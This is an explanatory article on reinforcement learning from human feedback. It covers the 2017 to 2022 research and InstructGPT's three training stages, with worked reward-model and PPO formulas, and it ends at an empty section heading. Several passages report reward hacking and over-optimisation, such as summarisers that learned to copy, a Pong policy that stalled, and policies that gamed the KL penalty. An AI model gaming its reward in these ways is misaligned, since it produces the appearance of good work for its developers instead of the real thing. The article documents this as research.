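# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for helpful and harmless assistants: the original method and its costs

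## Learning from human comparisons, 2017 to 2021

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People usually compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns from thousands of these choices to score any output, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that score well. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to modern neural networks in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to text in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI and a newer company, Anthropic, each used it to turn a language model into a general-purpose assistant, and later assistants followed the method used in those two projects.

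The method starts with a pretrained language model. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on text that typically runs to hundreds of billions of tokens, adjusting its parameters to make each actual next token slightly more probable. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

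This procedure does not train the model to be useful. A question on the internet may be followed by a careful answer, a joke or another question, and a good predictor has to give each some probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training to imitate example responses, narrows this range but does not fully solve the problem. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave three reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. The model is also trained to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones. And when it writes, it continues from its own earlier words rather than a person's, so it can end up in situations that its training examples never covered.

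Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, a reward is a number that measures how well things went, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, each action is a token, and the reward comes when the response is complete. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for how good an answer is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

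Simple formulas for scoring text fail in much the same way. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scores matched human annotators' choices about 57% of the time for summaries from their supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from their better, feedback-trained model.

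People can often recognise a good result that they could neither define nor produce. But they cannot judge everything a reinforcement learning system does, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Researchers can instead collect a modest number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model to score the system's behaviour.

### From comparisons to a score

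In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked annotators for marks out of ten, but abandoned this approach. Good annotators used the scale differently, their marks drifted as the model changed, and careless workers could pass the quality checks when most marks were sevens and eights. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found that people compare more consistently than they score. A comparison carries less information than a careful mark, but its meaning is roughly the same across annotators.

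To get from comparisons back to numbers, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that A is chosen is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of two points gives 88%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of zero.

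The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve in different units. A player who leads by d Elo points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games. Setting the two formulas equal makes one reward-model point worth 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 Elo points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives this conversion for Anthropic's assistant. A lead of 174 Elo points means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%.

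The formula simplifies human judgement by placing every response on a single scale, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this rule. As Ziegler and colleagues observed, someone choosing between flawed summaries has to weigh accuracy against coverage and grammar, and people answering honestly weigh them differently. The formula also implies that people almost never choose a response that scores far below the alternative, but people misread things and press the wrong key at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Still, the formula fits real data rather well. When Bai and colleagues compared it with their annotators' choices, the rates predicted by a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons very nearly matched the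 actual ones.

### Games and simulated robots

The 2017 system ran three processes at the same time. The policy played a game or moved a simulated robot, training on the reward model's current scores. Software cut pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and sent them to a person, who picked the better clip, declared a tie, or said the pair was impossible to judge. The reward model kept retraining on these answers as they came in. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people mainly about the pairs on which the models disagreed, though on some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

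The policy never received the true reward, and the researchers blacked out the score on the Atari screens. On eight simulated robot tasks, a policy trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro it did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the real score. Random play seldom overtakes another car, so the score provides little to learn from at first, but annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so the ranking of individual games is less reliable than the overall pattern.

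Most annotators were contractors who had been given a short description of the task. Annotators typically spent three to five seconds on a pair, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. For one Atari game, the researchers estimated that a day of computing cost about $25 and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, assuming the US minimum wage. They also taught behaviours for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

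One of their control experiments exposed a lasting weakness of the method. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program in place of the human annotator, and did not update the reward model after that. In Pong, the table-tennis game, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, repeating the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from clips of early, clumsy play, and the policy then reached situations those clips had not shown. Collecting new comparisons during training corrected this.

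Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined human comparisons with recordings of expert play, again without using the game's own score. Across nine games, the combination beat pure imitation of the experts in seven and reached superhuman play in two. They also reported cases of reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score from the reward model without doing what people intended.

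### Moving to text

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Annotators chose the best of four responses, so they compared more options for each prompt they read. In the simplest tasks, the model continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens, and annotators picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation. Judges preferred a model trained on about 5,000 of these choices to the original in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

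A reward model trained on ordinary prose gives meaningless scores to other text, and training a policy to maximize those scores will push it toward such text. To prevent this, the researchers added a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated by sampling text from the new model, dividing each sample's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. For the happiness task, the researchers held the divergence near 10 over 24 tokens, which means the new model gave each token it wrote, on average, about one and a half times the probability the old model would have given it. In a trial run without the penalty,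 the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

A bug also showed what the KL penalty does. Someone tidying the code accidentally flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. With the reward flipped, the model trained towards whatever annotators liked least. That alone would have produced nonsense, but flipping the penalty as well kept the text fluent. Annotators had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

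Summaries were harder. Models trained on 60,000 human choices for each of two collections, news articles and Reddit posts, beat the human-written reference summaries 84% of the time on news and 96% on Reddit. These rates were suspiciously high, and when Ziegler and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that the models were mostly copying. On news, 98% of the sentences in their summaries came whole from the article, and on Reddit 71% came whole from the post. The models did skip opening greetings such as "hi" or "hello", which earned them the name "smart copiers". But a simple program that copied the first three sentences of the text still beat them in both collections.

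The annotators' preference for copied text was partly reasonable. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, against 19 from a model fine-tuned on the reference summaries. But accuracy cannot fully explain the preference, because annotators also preferred copied text to good summaries written by people. The researchers' explanation was that checking whether a summary copies the source is much quicker than checking whether it is right, so annotators who mainly checked for copying could work fast. The reward model learned to favour copying, and the policy was trained on that reward. The problem was hard to catch because the system trained on comparisons almost as soon as they arrived, so bad ones had often affected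 the models before anyone noticed.

So when Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation a year later, many of their changes were to how they worked with annotators. They collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to inspect them. They trained each annotator on examples, explained disagreements, answered questions in a shared chat room and sometimes held video calls. Annotators had to write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. By the end, annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

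The researchers trained their models in a sequence that later projects kept. They first fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then collected comparisons between summaries (64,832 in the published dataset) and trained a reward model on them. Finally, they trained the policy against the reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

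Annotators preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The comparison between the two models is more telling than the comparison with the references, because the people who wrote the posts had written the references hastily, and annotators gave only 23% of them full marks for overall quality. They gave full marks to 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries. That model also summarised news articles, which it had never trained on, almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on them.

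Length accounts for part of the gain. The trained models wrote longer summaries within the allowed limit, and longer summaries cover more. After the researchers corrected for length, the larger model still beat the references about 65% of the time, about five points less than before. Length explained about a third of its advantage over supervised training. The reward model also tended to favour longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

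More training against the reward model did not fix such flaws. In a test with an earlier reward model, light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, an effect called over-optimisation. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

The method had also become more expensive since the Atari experiments. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of annotators' time. For that reason, Stiennon and colleagues were unable to run the obvious control, which was to spend the same effort on having people write excellent summaries and train a model to imitate them. Their result shows that feedback beats imitation of ordinary human examples. They left open how it would compare with imitation of the best examples that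 the same money could buy.

### An aim for assistants

A summary has a fairly clear purpose, but a general assistant may face any request, so somebody has to decide what "better" means before annotators can choose between responses. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out Anthropic's criteria: an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details, and steers people away from ill-informed plans, such as building a website in assembly language, a notation close to raw machine code. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes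 care with sensitive advice.

They admitted that the terms are vague and that the aims can conflict, since helping one person may harm another. In principle, helpfulness and harmlessness could be treated as a single aim, because withholding a benefit is a kind of harm. They kept the two separate for a practical reason, which is that people find it easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit.

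The same work suggested that comparisons would suit this aim. Askell and colleagues trained models on pairs of good and bad examples, either to imitate the good one or to score it above the bad one. Scoring worked far better where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries. The two methods did about equally well where an answer is either right or wrong, as when code passes or fails its tests. Most of what people ask an assistant for is surely of the first kind. Because good comparisons are expensive, they also trained their reward models first on millions of existing pairs from public websites, such as a popular and a less popular answer to the same question on Stack Exchange. This first stage noticeably improved the accuracy of the larger models when they were then trained on only about 500 purpose-made pairs.

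Their simplest method needed no comparisons. Two of the researchers wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, and placed it before each new conversation. The model then responded in the same manner. None of the examples showed a refusal, yet the model often declined to take part in harmful behaviour, apparently because declining fitted the assistant's character in the examples.

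A prompt of that length takes up space in the limited text a model can process at once, and it uses computation every time. Fine-tuning on the prompt would avoid this, but it has a different effect. A model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 will confidently continue with 64, whereas fine-tuning it on the same list teaches it to expect counting in texts, but not to begin a new text with 64.

Context distillation avoids the problem by training a model to behave as if the prompt were present. Askell and colleagues put the prompt in front of a large number of texts, half of them general pretraining data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, over each text and recorded the probabilities it gave to the 50 most likely tokens at every position. Then they removed the prompt and trained a model to reproduce those probabilities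 from the text alone, by minimizing the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

People who talked with both the prompted model and its distilled copy only slightly preferred the prompted one, choosing it about 53% of the time, a lead of roughly 20 Elo points. Distilled models of this kind became the starting point for the reinforcement learning that Bai and colleagues described four months later.

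## The three training stages of InstructGPT, early 2022

InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for versions of its language model GPT-3 that it trained to follow written instructions. GPT-3 had up to 175 billion parameters, and customers used it through OpenAI's API, a service that let their software send text to the model and receive a continuation. GPT-3 often added more text to an instruction instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked both models in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

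In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took the sequence that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries (supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then PPO) and applied it to whatever tasks OpenAI's customers requested. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still presented these stages as the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

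### Where the prompts came from

Few instructions were available at first because GPT-3's customers tended to write the beginning of a document for the model to finish, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped after the second name. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked annotators to write three kinds of prompts: tasks they made up themselves, instructions with several solved examples, and prompts matching the uses that companies had described when applying for API access.

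A model trained on this material went online in January 2021, and the people who tried it supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they typed. The researchers removed personal information and near-duplicates, took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested their models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Almost half of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were general questions, and 11% were requests for ideas. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

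About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses. OpenAI hired them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It first gave them a screening test that measured how well they recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'.

### Stage 1: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

In the first stage, annotators read a prompt and wrote the response they would have wanted from the model. The training set had 12,725 prompts, and annotators wrote 11,295 of them. The prompts were somewhat less varied than these numbers suggest, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by pairing it with different sets of solved examples. The responses were also short, and half of those to annotators' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

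As in pretraining, the model predicts the demonstration token by token. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.1 gives 2.3, and 0.001 gives 6.9.

The researchers trained the model for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Training past the first epoch improved its responses, according to both the reward model and human raters, even though the loss on demonstrations held back for testing had begun to rise. Such a rise normally means that a model is memorising its examples and that training should stop.

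Ouyang and colleagues report this without explaining it. A likely reason is that the loss depends on one annotator's exact wording, while a request for a story has many good answers. After many epochs, a model strongly favors one way of responding. If the annotator's story opens with "Once upon a time" and the model was almost certain of a different opening, the loss is high, even though the model's own story may be just as good. The researchers chose their final SFT models by reward-model score because it had predicted human preferences better than the loss. The stages overlapped in practice, since a reward model from the second stage helped select the final model from the first.

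### Stage 2: a reward model trained on rankings

Qualities such as politeness and creativity are hard to teach by demonstration because, as Liu and colleagues point out, no single correct response captures them. In the second stage, annotators therefore judged model-written responses, most sampled from SFT models and some from earlier PPO models. The training set covered 33,207 prompts.

For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. Each comparison takes less time to collect this way because the annotator reads the prompt only once.

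Suppose a customer asks for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, makes friends with a seal and goes home. Response A tells the whole story. Response B tells it well but leaves the bear at the beach. Response C is a list of possible titles, and response D repeats the request. An annotator who ranks them in that order, from best to worst, has made six choices: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D.

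The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The original layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token, and the researchers replaced it with one that outputs a single number. The model reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score, r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for its parameters. For one prompt, its training loss is

loss(θ) = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × Σ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

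In each comparison, y_w is the response that the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. The sum Σ runs over all the comparisons for the prompt, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry curve, where z is the gap between the two scores. The loss for each prompt is therefore the average negative log probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choices, and training averages this loss over prompts.

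Suppose the reward model scores the four stories at 1.5, 0.7, −0.3 and −1.1. The gap between A and B is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the annotator prefers A. The annotator did prefer A, so the loss for this comparison is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the annotator chosen B, to which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss would have been 1.17. A 50% prediction always gives a loss of 0.69. The losses for the other five comparisons are between 0.07 and 0.37, and the average over all six is 0.24.

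Training moves the two scores more when the annotator's choice is more surprising, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the other choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.69, a label preferring A widens the gap between the scores with a push of 0.31, while a label preferring B narrows it with a push of 0.69. If A is in fact better, a mistaken label therefore moves the scores more than twice as much as a correct one.

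The researchers first shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking share responses. In a ranking of four responses, each response appears in three of the six comparisons, and in a ranking of nine, each appears in eight. The model may therefore update on the same response up to eight times during one pass, and these models tended to overfit after seeing their data just once.

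The solution was to treat all the comparisons from a prompt as one batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. The model no longer overfitted, and it predicted held-out choices much better. It also needed less computation, because it scored each of nine responses once and reused the scores in all 36 comparisons. Averaging over each prompt's comparisons keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Each update used 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons in total.

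The researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with reference summaries. Story A's score of 1.5 is therefore well above that of a typical human-written response.

InstructGPT used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. That also made it less suitable as a starting point for the value function, another model used in the third stage, which begins as a copy of the reward model. Running two more models of that size would also have required far more compute during reinforcement learning. In early experiments, policies trained with the smaller reward model were equally strong. Later researchers made large reward models work. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a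 weaker KL penalty improved training with reward models of 70 billion parameters but did not help with smaller ones.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular annotators by splitting their annotators into five groups and training on four groups at a time. The resulting models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. The models had little room to improve, since two annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

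### Stage 3: reinforcement learning with PPO

The third stage runs without annotators. In each episode, the software draws a customer's prompt at random, the policy writes one response, and the reward model scores it. The researchers ran about 256,000 episodes on 31,144 prompts, so the policy answered each prompt roughly eight times.

The policy did not start from the SFT model with 16 epochs of training. It started from a separate model that had trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in, because this mixture gave slightly better results. A frozen copy of the same starting model serves as the reference for the KL penalty. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

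objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_φ(z) ]

Here φ stands for the policy's parameters, π_φ(y | x) is the probability the policy assigns to response y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability of the same response under the frozen starting model. The first E is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reward model's score is still r_θ(x, y), with its parameters θ now fixed. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, E_pretrain is an average over such passages, and γ sets the term's weight. The researchers call the method PPO when γ is zero and PPO-ptx when they include this term, with γ at 27.8. Unless they state otherwise, "InstructGPT" means a PPO-ptx model.

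#### The KL penalty in the example

Suppose story A is 100 tokens long and, after some training, the policy gives each token about 1.22 times the probability that the starting model gave it. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2, which adds up to about 20 over 100 tokens. Multiplying by 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.4, so the reward for story A is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. If the policy has not changed its probability for story B, B has no penalty and its reward stays at 0.7.

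Story A still has the higher reward, so training continues to favour it. The two rewards become equal when A's log ratio reaches 40, because 40 × 0.02 is 0.8, which is A's lead. Leaving the pretraining term aside, the objective is at its maximum when reward minus penalty is the same for every possible response to a prompt. For these two stories, the policy would then have raised the odds of A over B by a factor of e^40, or about 1.5 per token over 100 tokens. With β at 2 instead of 0.02, the odds for the whole story would rise by a factor of only 1.5, and the policy would learn almost nothing. Consistent with this, human ratings were poor with β at 0 and with β at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

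A large enough gain in score can still outweigh the KL penalty. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline with public models. In two runs with their smallest policy, the KL divergence climbed to around 50 and 85, yet the reward after the penalty, which training maximises, was higher than in other runs. Some of the summaries had no spaces between the words, and GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred these policies' summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time.

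#### The value function

The reward model scores only the complete response, but the policy has to learn which of the response's 100 tokens contributed to that score. PPO handles this with the value function, a second scoring model that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. In InstructGPT, the value function also had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. It trains alongside the policy to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

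The predictions give every token a small verdict of its own:

δ_t = R_t + V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the predicted reward before the policy writes token t, and V(s_t+1) is the prediction afterwards. R_t is the reward for token t. For most tokens this is only the token's share of the KL penalty, about −0.004 in the example, but the last token also receives the reward model's score. Suppose the value function predicts 0.9 as the bear says goodbye to the seal, and 1.2 once the policy has written "home". Then δ is −0.004 + 1.2 − 0.9, or about 0.3, and training makes the policy more likely to write "home" at that point. In story B the prediction would fall as the ending approached with the bear still at the beach, so δ would be negative for those tokens.

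Because a prediction can be wrong, PPO adds the δ values of later tokens to the token's own, giving less weight to those further away. The total is the token's advantage, A_t. A positive advantage means that the outcome from that token on was better than expected. Huang and colleagues observed that a trained value function behaves much like a reward model that scores every token.

They also describe a problem with this setup. The reward model learns to give meaningful scores only at the special token that marks the end of a text, so a response cut off by the length limit has no valid score. They gave every such response a fixed score of −1, which also trained the policy to finish within the limit.

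#### The clipped update

The policy could now simply make tokens with positive advantages more probable and the rest less probable. The danger lies in the size of the step. The advantages describe responses that the policy wrote before the update, and after a large change they may no longer apply. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the step by maximising this quantity, averaged over tokens:

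min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

The ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

If the word "home" has an advantage of 0.3, the expression equals 0.3 before the update, when the ratio is 1. As the policy makes the word more probable, the expression rises to 0.36 at a ratio of 1.2 and then stops, so this response gives no incentive to raise the probability further. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability ends once it has fallen by 20%. The minimum matters when an update moves the probability the wrong way. If the probability of "home" has fallen by half, the clipped value is fixed at 0.24 and gives no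 incentive to change it, while the unclipped value is 0.15 and still rises with the ratio. Taking the smaller value preserves the incentive to make the word more probable again.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the update on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2. The version without any limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended up far worse than random behaviour.

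Clipping discourages the policy from moving far from its version a few steps earlier, but the policy can still change a lot over hundreds of updates. The KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the frozen starting model. Clipping may have had little effect in InstructGPT, because the policy was never more than a few small steps away from the version that had written the responses. The researchers collected 512 responses at a time, divided them into eight groups of 64, and used each group for one update before collecting new responses.

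#### The pretraining term

Early experiments with plain PPO made the models worse at several standard language tests. To counter this, the researchers added the last term of the objective, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text. At each update, they computed one adjustment from the responses and another from a sample of GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied the second by 27.8, and applied both together. They used eight pretraining passages for every response, which doubled the training time. With only four per response, the model often got worse at predicting ordinary text during training.

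A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler than the pretraining term, and OpenAI tried it on the smallest model. Even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value, and with the original GPT-3 as the reference, the test scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably fell short because it is computed only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly measure changes in how the model handles other text. The pretraining term does. *Safe RLHF* (2023) later combined PPO with the same kind of term.

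### What annotators preferred

In the main test, annotators compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

That second comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which does better with a carefully written prompt that shows it the desired pattern. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing such prompts, and they used the reward model to choose the best one. Annotators still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time. The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but the results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3. Annotators who had produced none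 of the training data had similar preferences.

A good prompt improved GPT-3 considerably, and fine-tuning on demonstrations improved it further. Reinforcement learning added another clear gain, with annotators preferring the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. The reward model, trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, scored about 256,000 new responses during this stage, far too many for a team of 40 people to judge one by one. The pretraining term made little difference to what annotators preferred.

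Using real requests for the demonstrations and rankings also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks with instructions, FLAN and T0. The resulting models performed about as well as well-prompted GPT-3 and worse than the SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts. The public collections consist largely of tasks that can be graded automatically, such as classification and questions with short answers. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

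OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Consistent with this view, InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data. However, when asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote mostly in English but kept calling the frog "groda", the Swedish word.

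### Truthfulness and toxicity

InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text. It added information that was not in the prompt in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The researchers also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the largest models, an automatic grader rated 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model, 75% for the PPO model and 69% for the PPO-ptx model. By this measure, almost the entire gain came from reinforcement learning, though two of the test's creators warned the researchers that the grader overstated the PPO models' gains. Human raters found a smaller improvement, with InstructGPT giving true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest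 InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

InstructGPT still made other mistakes. It tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories about why it might be. It sometimes hedged when a question had a plain answer, and it did less well when an instruction contained several conditions.

When the researchers told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the difference disappeared. When they told the models to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. The largest InstructGPT model then averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, against 0.29 for GPT-3. On two tests for social stereotypes, InstructGPT was no less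 biased than GPT-3.

### Losses on public benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to prefer models without this training. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored on four tests. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and the DROP questions often require arithmetic. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a description. In the fourth test, it translates French into English. Higher scores are better, and "with examples" means that the prompt included solved examples of the task.

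| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
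| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, without examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With examples in the prompt, plain PPO lowered the model's scores on SQuADv2, DROP and translation by between a fifth and a third. The pretraining term recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Without examples, it recovered less. The most extreme case was DROP, where the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and the pretraining term raised it only to 15.2. Most of that loss occurred before reinforcement learning, since the SFT model scored only 15.8, and the pretraining term mainly reversed losses from the reinforcement learning stage.

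The researchers warned that this repair could bring back some toxic and biased behaviour, because it trains the model on more pretraining text. That text contains the material they wanted the model to stop imitating, so they suggested filtering it first.

### The models that customers used

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, but customers received different models from the ones described above. OpenAI noted in a footnote to its announcement that it had trained them with a "similar but slightly different training method" that used the same human feedback. Many outside researchers missed the footnote and attributed the quirks of the API model text-davinci-002 to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, corrected the error. According to a reply there that drew on OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning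 on human demonstrations and on model responses that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use PPO to train its successor, text-davinci-003. Early impressions of text-davinci-002 are therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model.

### Harmful instructions

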